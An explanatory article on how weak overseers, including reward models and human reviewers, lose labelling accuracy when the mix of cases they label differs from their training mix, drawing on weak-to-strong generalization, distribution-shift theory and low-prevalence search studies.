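# When a Weak Overseer Is Trained on One Mix of Cases and Asked to Label Another

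## What is the mismatch between an overseer's training and its work?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which attributed the difficulty to the time that checking takes. In its example, a user could judge an office-cleaning robot's work by spending a few hours looking over the office, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Later work shifted the emphasis from supervisors' time to their ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after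 the models reach broadly human-level performance.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the alignment of these overseers is unverified. Researchers have also proposed more elaborate protocols, such as a debate between two models in front of a human judge, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

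An overseer is a person or system that supplies the labels, preferences or scores used to train another model, called its student. It is weak when it is less capable than the student. Every overseer learned its task on a particular mix of cases, but the cases it has to label often come in different proportions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats errors on unfamiliar data as a separate problem from oversight, and notes that a model tends to be confident when it makes them. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones without signalling that its output is unreliable. An overseer's errors on unfamiliar cases involve both problems, because they become another model's training data.

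### People, weak models and reward models

The field ultimately cares about human overseers, whom Bowman and colleagues study with a design called sandwiching. The researchers pick a task on which a model does better than typical participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the result. In a simplified trial that used existing answer keys instead of experts, people who could question a chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on two question-answering tasks.

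Experiments can use a small model in place of the people. This makes them quick and cheap to run, with any pair of models and on any task that has true labels. They are less realistic, though, because a small model's errors may not resemble a person's.

The reward model is the overseer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. People compare responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on these comparisons to give each response a numerical score r. It estimates the probability that people prefer response 2 to response 1 as σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for response 2 gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, now called the policy,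 to produce responses that score highly.

The appeal of this arrangement is that people need not rate everything the policy does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, rest it on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes reward models and other AI judges as cheap approximations of an expensive oversight signal, less accurate than that signal and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. RLHF therefore has two layers of oversight. People oversee the reward model and the reward model oversees the policy, and at each layer the overseer can meet cases unlike those it learned from. (In the lower layer the policy itself writes the cases, so they drift as training goes on.)

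### Training mix, pool and target distribution

Suppose a software company uses a small model, the grader, to mark each code change as safe to merge or not. The grader learned from past changes with known outcomes, which are its training mix. Nearly all of them were routine, such as renamed variables, small bug fixes and new tests. Only 5 in 100 touched security, such as logins, permissions or encryption.

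The company now wants a stronger model, the student, to do the same job. The company has a large backlog of changes from a security overhaul, half of them security changes. No one has time to label them, so the grader will. This backlog is the pool, and each of the grader's verdicts, right or wrong, is a weak label. After learning from these labels, the student will work on the ordinary review queue (the target distribution), where one change in five concerns security.

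*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses η_ℓ for the rarer group's share of the overseer's labelled data and η_u for its share of the unlabelled pool. If η_t is its share of the target distribution, the company has η_ℓ = 0.05, η_u = 0.5 and η_t = 0.2.

The gap between the overseer's training mix and the pool it labels affects how good the weak labels are, while the gap between that pool and the target cases affects whether the student practises on the cases it will later face. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) calls the training mix, pool and target the source, fine-tuning and target data, respectively. Its example of an overseer working outside its training is a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine, or mislabels diseases that are rare in her usual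 practice.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Most of the direct evidence comes from variations on one experimental design, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the overseer.
2. Run the overseer on cases held out from its training and keep its predictions as weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
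4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

A student might simply learn to reproduce the overseer, mistakes included. The hope is that the larger model already represents the task well from pretraining, so that the weak labels only have to draw out an ability and need not teach it. The amount by which the student beats its overseer is the weak-to-strong gain. Dividing by the gain that was available gives the performance gap recovered:

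PGR = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as if it had learned from true labels. A PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its overseer, and a negative PGR means that it did worse. In one image-classification run, the overseer was AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. A second student in the same experiment had a higher PGR, 57.8%, but reached only 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%. PGR measures each student against its own ceiling, so a higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate student.

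How much a student gains also depends on what kind of mistakes the overseer makes. Burns and colleagues built sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, the student could average out the noise and become much more accurate than its labels. It gained little when they made the overseer's predictions easy for it to reproduce exactly. In an extreme version, they wrote the overseer's prediction into the prompt, and the average PGR on their language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

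In the main experiments, all three distributions came from one source, though a side experiment on learning from easy cases only was an exception. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the overseer on one half and had it label the other. They did the same with the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. For chess, they randomly sampled 50,000 puzzles to train the overseer, another 50,000 for it to label and 5,000 for the test. They also balanced the language datasets so that the two possible answers were about equally common. Jeon and colleagues note that the original framework assumes a common distribution throughout. The headline results therefore come from overseers labelling the same mix of cases they were trained on. In those results, large students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks and usually about a tenth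 on reward modelling.

### Four ways for cases to change

A distribution over cases x and their right answers y can be split in two ways. One splits it into how common each case is, p(x), and which answer goes with it, p(y|x). The other splits it into how common each answer is, p(y), and which cases go with it, p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines types of shift by holding one of these factors fixed while another changes.

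Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and has to work at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

Under **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, flu is more common in winter than in summer, but its symptoms are the same. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a cough and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a cough has a 32% chance of having it. If 30% have flu, that chance rises to 79%. The best guess for the same patient therefore changes, which doesn't happen under covariate shift.

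**Subpopulation shift** means that the same groups of cases are present before and after the shift, but in different proportions. Liu and colleagues use the familiar example of telling cows from camels in photos. Most cows stand on pasture and most camels in desert, so the minority group is cows in desert and camels on pasture. This group may make up 5% of one photo collection and 40% of another.

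Finally, the right answer for the same case can change, which the literature calls **concept shift**. Formally, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. If a town lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, driving at 40 becomes illegal even though the traffic hasn't changed.

These types of shift can overlap in practice. The company's backlog involves subpopulation shift, and it also involves covariate shift as long as a change would get the same verdict wherever it appeared. A new company rule against some encryption library would add concept shift. One can't identify the type of shift from the cases alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, since it concerns answers in the new distribution that nobody has seen yet.

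Weak supervision involves a mild form of concept shift even when the mix of cases stays the same. The overseer mislabels some inputs, so the student trains on one labeling rule and is tested on another. Burns and colleagues describe their main setup in roughly these terms, as closer to concept shift and noisy labels than to covariate shift. A change in the mix of cases between the overseer's training and its labeling work adds a further shift.

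### An overseer that has not changed

The simplest case needs only arithmetic. Say the company's grader is right on 95% of routine changes and 60% of security changes, wherever they appear. If a fraction η of the cases are security changes, the share of correct labels is

0.95 × (1 − η) + 0.60 × η = 0.95 − 0.35η

Every ten points of extra security work cost 3.5 points of label accuracy. For 10,000 cases from each distribution:

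| Distribution | Security share | Correct labels | Errors on routine changes | Errors on security changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 5% | 93.25% | 475 | 200 |
| Pool | 50% | 77.5% | 250 | 2,000 |
| Target | 20% | 88% | 400 | 800 |

A developer who tested the grader on held-out cases from its training mix would expect 675 errors in 10,000 labels. The same grader makes 2,250 errors in the pool, more than three times as many. Security changes also account for a larger share of the errors, 89% in the pool compared with 30% on the training mix. Errors that cluster in a recognisable group look more like the kind a student can learn to copy than like random noise, though only an experiment can show whether a particular student does copy them.

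The table also shows why it matters where one measures the overseer's accuracy. If the student scores 91% on the review queue and would have scored 96% with true labels, the right comparison is with the grader's 88% on the same queue, which gives a PGR of 3 / 8, or 37.5%. Using the 93.25% from the grader's own test would give about −82%, wrongly suggesting that training had harmed the student. Using the 77.5% from the pool would give 73%.

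A change of mix can also raise label accuracy. On a backlog with no security changes, the grader would be right 95% of the time, which is better than on its training mix. But a student trained on that backlog would have had no practice on security changes, which make up a fifth of its future work.

Holding the 95% and the 60% fixed assumes that the backlog contains more security changes, but of the same kind the grader learned from. If the overhaul brought in an encryption library that the grader wasn't trained on, the 60% could fall too, and the proportions alone would no longer be enough to predict the damage.

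## When does a change of mix make an overseer's labels worse?

The company's grader gets 60% of security changes right. We have treated that figure as fixed so far, but it may depend on the training mix. The same model trained on as many security changes as routine ones might get 80% right. The theory of distribution shift is about this kind of loss, the difference in accuracy between an overseer trained on one mix and the overseer the same method would have produced from the mix it has to label.

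If the right answer to each case stays the same, a change of mix can make the overseer's labels worse for two reasons. The overseer may be unable to represent the right rule, so training produces a compromise that suits the common cases. Or it may be able to represent the rule but have been trained on too few of the rarer cases to learn it. More training data from the same mix helps only with the second problem.

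In the theorems below, "target" means the pool, because the overseer labels the cases in it. The theorems don't involve the cases that the student will face later.

### A straight line on a curve

Suppose the right answer is y = x², the training cases lie evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and the overseer can only fit straight lines. The line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. It is never off by more than 1/6 in this range, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curve rises further and further above the line. At x = 2 the line gives 1.83 when the right answer is 4, and the mean squared error from 1 to 2 is about 1.34, which is 241 times the error on the training range.

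A straight line can approximate y = x² well between 1 and 2. The line y = 3x − 13/6 has an error of 0.0056 there, but training only on cases between 0 and 1 gives an overseer no basis for choosing it. A quadratic fitted to either range recovers y = x² and is right on both. A model is misspecified when it can't represent the true relation exactly, however much data it is trained on, which is true here of the line but not the quadratic.

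Most changes of mix are less drastic than a move to an entirely new range. In the table below, common cases lie between 0 and 1 and rare cases between 1 and 2. The rows differ in how many rare cases the training mix contains. All figures are mean squared errors, calculated for unlimited training data without noise.

| Overseer | Common cases | Rare cases | Pool with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
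| Line, no rare cases in training | 0.006 | 1.339 | 0.672 |
| Line, 5% rare cases in training | 0.022 | 0.508 | 0.265 |
| Line, 50% rare cases in training | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Quadratic, any training mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 5% rare cases in training, the line has an error of 0.046 on its own mix and 0.265 on the pool. Even the best line for the pool has an error of 0.089, so that much comes from using a line at all. The other 0.176 comes from training on the wrong mix, and more cases from the same mix wouldn't reduce it.

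Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analyzed the general case of maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Least squares is maximum likelihood for normally distributed noise. If the model is misspecified and data are plentiful, it is best to weight each training case by its importance weight, which is how many times more common the case is in the new distribution than in the old one. If the model is correctly specified, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights every case equally, is best. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and importance weights.

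Tian (2024) explains this briefly in the slides for *Lecture 3*. At any single input x, the true parameters give the observed answers an average log-probability at least as high as any other parameters do. The true parameters are therefore best at every input, and they remain best however common each input is. A misspecified model has no parameters that are best everywhere, so fitting it means trading errors on some inputs against errors on others, and the best trade depends on the mix.

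*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) makes explicit that a "correctly specified" model has to match the truth on both distributions. Suppose the right answer is y = x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If the training cases all lie between 0 and 1, the line y = x fits them perfectly, so no test on the training mix can reveal a problem. On cases spread evenly between 1 and 2, the line's mean squared error is 1/3.

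The same pattern appears in larger models. *TILT* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately misspecified neural model and 4,096-dimensional inputs. When the training and test distributions matched, ordinary training did about as well as two methods that correct for covariate shift. As the difference between the distributions grew, the gains from the paper's own correction became clearer.

### When ordinary training needs no correction

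Shimodaira's result holds in the limit of infinite data and compares maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) extends it to finite data and to every possible algorithm. The paper proves that if the model is well specified, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training mix alone has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor, even compared with methods that also use the pool.

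The theorem needs several conditions besides correct specification:

- The change of mix is a pure covariate shift.
- The loss is smooth and has a single minimum.
- The training mix carries some information about every parameter.
- The number of training cases exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters and the size of the shift.

The guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood holds even without the limit on importance weights that many earlier results assumed, but it fails when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood can then settle on the wrong parameters no matter how much data it gets, in cases where the weighted version finds the best available fit.

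"Optimal" here means that nothing else does better with the same data. The error can still be large. According to the theorem, the overseer's extra loss on the pool, compared with the true parameters, is of the order of

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training cases. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the cases in the training mix and the pool, respectively, distinguish between nearby parameter values. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Without a shift the two matrices cancel and the trace is just the number of parameters. It is large when answers in the pool depend heavily on parameters about which the training cases reveal little.

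Ge and colleagues calculate the trace exactly for linear regression. If an overseer has 100 independent inputs and each one shifts by one standard deviation, the trace rises from 100 to 200, so the extra loss doubles. The number of cases their proof requires grows much more, from about the number of inputs to about its cube, ignoring constants.

### Thin coverage

Thin coverage makes labels worse by increasing this remaining error. Suppose 950 of an overseer's 1,000 training cases come from one group and 50 from another, and the answers vary equally in both. The standard error of an average, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. It is therefore √(950/50), or about 4.4, times as large for the smaller group. If the overseer has to learn what share of each group is unsafe, and the true share is half in both,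 its standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the larger group and 7.1 for the smaller one. This gap arises without any misspecification, and ten times as much data from the same mix would reduce the smaller group's standard error to 2.2 points.

An overseer rarely learns about each group in isolation, though. What the grader learns about renamed variables may help it to read an encryption patch. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's expected loss as

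σ² / n_gᵖ + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total. The σ² term shrinks only as the overseer sees more of the group itself, while the τ² term shrinks with data of any kind. The constant δ is a floor that no amount of data removes, and the loss from misspecification sits there. One consequence is that if the groups have the same constants, the training mix that minimises average loss across the population contains more of the minority than the population does, because the first cases from a small group reduce its loss the most.

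A few training cases from the new range can greatly reduce the error, as the quadratic from the earlier example shows. Without noise, it recovered the whole curve from cases between 0 and 1. With noise in the answers, its extra mean squared error is about σ² × Tr / n, where σ² is now the variance of the noise. The trace is 3 for new cases between 0 and 1 and 255 for cases between 1 and 2, because uncertainty about the curvature has little effect inside the training range but a rapidly growing effect outside it. If just 5% of the training cases came from between 1 and 2, the trace there would fall from 255 to about 20.

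Still, with 1,000 training cases and a noise variance of 0.01, a trace of 255 adds an error of only 0.0026, while the line's error in the same range is 1.34. Thin coverage multiplies an error that shrinks with more data, but the error from misspecification remains.

Counting training cases can also mislead, because some cases carry no useful information. *TILT* includes a test in which the function to be learned is a sum of sine waves and many training points are at exactly x = 0. Every such wave is zero there, so those points give no information about the function, however many there are. An overseer can likewise train on thousands of trivial cases and learn nothing from them.

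Training coverage can also get thinner without limit relative to the target mix. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with training cases spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target density of −log(x). In the lowest hundredth of the range, the target has 5.6 times as many cases as the training mix. In the lowest ten-thousandth, it has about 10 times as many, and the ratio keeps rising as x approaches zero.

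### Are weak overseers the most exposed?

A change of mix sometimes worsens a weak overseer's labels the most, because limited capacity can leave the overseer misspecified. But an overseer can be weak in several ways, and this explanation does not apply to all of them.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error on a group into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets. Variance is the error that comes from the particular training set the model happened to get. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information available. A gap in bias between two groups indicates that the model isn't flexible enough to fit both. The paper describes this as typical of linear models, which approximate a curved relation well only in small regions. A gap in variance can arise when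 a high-capacity model is trained on groups of unequal size.

So the inference holds when the overseer is too simple to learn the rule and the rule looks different in different parts of the pool. Suppose the grader can only learn that long changes without tests are risky. That may work for routine changes but fail on security changes, where a single altered line can be dangerous. Training will fit the grader to the routine changes because they make up 95% of its cases.

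The inference fails when the task is simple enough for a small model to represent the whole rule, because the model is then well specified. It also fails when the overseer is weak only because it has seen little data. Such an overseer may have plenty of capacity, which makes the effect of thin coverage worse. In the curve example, moving from the training range to the new one multiplies the error due to noise by 7 for the line and by 85 for the quadratic. If the noise variance is 1, the misspecified line is the better overseer for inputs between 1 and 2 when there are fewer than roughly 180 training cases, because the quadratic's uncertainty adds more error than the line's wrong shape.

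An overseer can also be weak because of what it can't see. A grader that reads the changed code but not the server's configuration will miss flaws that depend on both. Chen and colleagues class this as noise, which only extra information would remove, not a larger model or more cases. In their case studies of income, mortality in critical care and book ratings, they found that collecting more data was often a way to narrow the gaps between groups without losing accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that limited capacity causes most of the harm.

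A change of mix can make a strong model's labels worse too. Ge and colleagues argue that modern large models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified. This is plausible, but such a model still needs training cases that cover the ones it will label. Their theorem also doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which usually have many equivalent minima (swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output), and the number of cases it requires grows with the number of parameters.

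Training the overseer on more and more cases and plotting its error on the rare group can help tell the causes apart. If the error keeps falling, coverage was the problem. If it levels off well above zero, the cause is misspecification or missing information. Chen and colleagues warn that the error tends to be still falling at realistic sample sizes, which makes it hard to see where it will level off.

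Capacity does not help if the relation between inputs and labels changes. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, trained models on gene-activity measurements to predict an indirect score of how strongly cells responded to a genetic intervention. They measured the rank correlation between predictions and scores, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. A linear model reached 0.44 on held-out data from the same cells and day, and 0.40 when it had learned from a different cell line. When it learned from day 2 and was tested on day 7, the correlation fell to 0.008. XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, did better than the linear model within a single setting but reached only 0.056 across time. The measurements most closely related to the score had changed between the two days, so the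 models had learned a relation that no longer held. This is a single biological dataset, but it shows why both routes depend on the right answers staying the same.

### A bound on the damage

Ideally, one could compute in advance how much accuracy an overseer will lose. The best-known attempt is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For tasks with two possible answers, it gives an upper limit on a classifier's error on the target:

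ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- **ε_S(h)** is the error of the overseer h on its training mix, and ε_T(h) is its error on the pool.
- **d(S, T)** measures how different the two distributions look to models of the overseer's kind. Take any two classifiers that the overseer's model class H contains, and compare how often they disagree on the training mix with how often they disagree on the pool. The largest such gap, over all pairs, is ½ d. Its full name is the HΔH-divergence.
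- **λ** is the lowest combined error, on the training mix plus the pool, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

A further term covers the error of estimating d from samples, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The overseer's error on the pool is at most the error of h* on the pool plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on the training mix, which is at most the sum of their error rates on that mix. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

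The theorem doesn't assume covariate shift, but if the labelling rule changes, or if H is too limited to do well on both distributions, λ is large and the bound guarantees little. A richer model class can tighten the bound by lowering λ, but according to *DART* (2024) it also tends to loosen the bound by increasing d, because a richer class contains more pairs of classifiers whose disagreements can expose a difference between the distributions.

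The bound can be very loose. The company's grader has an error of 6.75% on the training mix and 22.5% on the pool, where the share of security changes rises from 5% to 50%. If H contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the security changes, ½ d is 0.45. The bound is then 0.0675 + 0.45 + λ, which is at least 51.75% and so higher than the 50% error of random guessing. If the grader were itself the best classifier of its kind on both distributions, λ would be 0.29 and the bound would be 81%.

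The bound is so high because it has to hold for every classifier in H, including one that gets all routine changes right and all security changes wrong. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) also attributes the bound's looseness to taking the worst case over all pairs of classifiers. The same change of mix raises the real grader's error by only 15.75 points.

The bound is also hard to use in practice. Estimating λ requires true labels from the pool, and anyone with enough of those could train on them directly. For neural networks, finding the worst pair of classifiers is computationally intractable. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 papers with bounds of this general type, none of which had calculated its whole bound on data. The researchers adapted four of the more promising bounds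 to neural networks and tested them on digit images and chest X-rays, with tasks chosen to satisfy the covariate shift assumption. All four put the maximum error above 100%. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the analysis.

The distance can still be useful for ranking. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in one product category and tested them in another. They approximated the distance between two categories by training a second classifier to predict which category a review came from. The sentiment classifiers tended to transfer worse between categories that were easier to tell apart. Ben-David and colleagues warned against using the bound to estimate the error numerically, since the distance alone was well over one half for books and DVDs. A company with several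 backlogs could use such a distance to guess which one its grader will label worst, but not to estimate how many labels will be wrong.

### When the share of unsafe cases changes

Label shift can mislead even a well-specified overseer with unlimited training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls it target shift.

Consider an overseer that flags 90% of unsafe changes (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of safe ones (its specificity). Label shift leaves both figures alone, but the meaning of a flag, like that of a cough in the flu example, depends on the base rate, here the share of changes that are unsafe:

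| Per 1,000 changes | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Safe changes flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Passes that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| All labels that are right | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so a developer who checks only accuracy will see no change. But the difference is large for a student trained on these labels, because at a base rate of 5%, about two thirds of the examples labelled "unsafe" are safe.

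A shift in the opposite direction can reduce accuracy far more. Suppose that the overseer sees only a warning light with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, and that it is trained on changes of which 5% are unsafe. Even when the light is on, a change is safe 68% of the time. The overseer therefore maximises its accuracy by ignoring the light and passing everything, which makes it right 95% of the time. On a pool where half the changes are unsafe, the same policy is right 50% of the time, while following the light would be right 90% of the time. The overseer learned the best rule for its training mix, and it would need to know the pool's base rate to correct that rule.

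## Do human overseers err when the mix changes?

Most of this research uses weak models in place of people, so it matters whether people make the same errors. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, largely because radiologists and baggage screeners look for things that are almost never there. They have found that a person's verdict on a case depends partly on how common such cases have been, or on how common the person believes them to be.

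### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked untrained volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The pictures imitated the overlapping, ambiguous shapes of an X-ray, according to the review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and raised fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

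Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the result but challenged its interpretation. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool among 3 to 18 objects, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of displays contained one. Half could not change their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, respectively. The others could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after corrections they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often do see the rare target, but only after they have pressed "absent".

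Haste can't be the whole explanation, though. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed high. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tried the opposite extreme, with targets present 98% of the time. False alarms rose even though people did not rush their "present" answers, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

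### A moved threshold or a loss of discrimination

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might miss more targets. Suppose that each code change gives a reviewer an impression of danger, which is a number. For safe changes the impressions follow a normal distribution around 0, and for unsafe changes they follow one around d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags a change when the impression exceeds a threshold. The distance d′ measures discrimination, which is how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds apart. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold above the midpoint between the two averages. Then

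share of unsafe changes flagged = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of safe changes flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If discrimination gets worse and the criterion stays at the midpoint, misses and false alarms both rise. If only the criterion rises, misses go up and false alarms go down.

Take the earlier overseer that flagged 90% of unsafe changes and passed 90% of safe ones. Those rates correspond to d′ = 2.56 and c = 0, which is the most accurate criterion when half of the changes are unsafe. If a share p is unsafe, the most accurate criterion is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′, and for p = 5% that is 1.15. For 1,000 changes of which 50 are unsafe:

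| | Criterion suited to a 50% mix | Criterion suited to a 5% mix |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes missed | 5 | 22 |
| Safe changes flagged | 95 | 7 |

A reviewer who adapts fully to the new mix makes less than a third as many errors overall as one who doesn't adapt, but misses more than four times as many unsafe changes. So the low-prevalence effect isn't necessarily irrational. It does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in safety work.

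The volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who could not correct their answers fit this pattern closely. Their average error rates imply a d′ of 3.7 both when tools were common and when they were rare, while the criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4. (The match is partly luck, since each false alarm rate rests on only six or seven errors.)

The wider literature shows the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence the criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Discrimination changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can indicate publication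 bias. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

This is fairly good news for anyone using the labels. A person whose criterion has moved can still tell good cases from bad ones, so some of the lost information may be recoverable, which it would not be if the person could no longer tell them apart.

### When people widen the category instead

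Levari and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes their best-known task, in which people sorted dots whose colours ran from blue to purple. Once blue dots became rare, people started to call some purple dots blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change and also reported it for threatening faces. People lower their criterion as the category gets rarer, so they produce false alarms instead of misses. A reviewer who did this on a backlog with few unsafe changes would start to flag harmless ones.

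Whether people miss more targets or raise more false alarms when targets become rare seems to depend largely on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran one search task in two versions, with targets present 80% or 20% of the time. The 106 people who learned after each trial whether they had been right missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 people who got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, which strengthens the habit of giving that answer. Without feedback, a long run of "absent" answers may make people doubt that they are recognising the target.

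Whether people know the rate may matter more than how they learned it. Fleck and Mitroff still found more misses when they gave no feedback but showed the target frequency before each set of trials. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise links the role of feedback to people with no prior knowledge of prevalence.

The evidence for the two effects is also uneven. Withholding feedback often removes the excess misses without reliably producing excess false alarms, as Caruso and colleagues report of recent studies on road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the reversal without feedback was too weak to be statistically reliable.

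An overseer labelling a pool normally gets no feedback on it, since nobody has the right answers, but feedback on earlier cases can still affect the labels. In the skin-lesion study, people who had completed a low-prevalence block with feedback were more conservative in the next block. Their situation resembles that of an overseer who learns on one mix and labels another, and the result suggests that the old criterion carries over at least for a while.

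### Radiologists and baggage screeners

The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where the share was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

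The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the laboratory), but the difference was not statistically significant. By the formulas above, the radiologists had a higher criterion in the clinic, as expected, but also somewhat worse discrimination (a d′ of 1.4 against 1.8). We can't tell from this study whether rarity caused both differences, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. For instance, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

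An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one. It measures discrimination across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't change when readers shift their criterion. Fleck and Mitroff cited the study's apparent failure to replicate the effect as a reason to look elsewhere for the cause of radiologists' errors. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which is consistent with a criterion shift.

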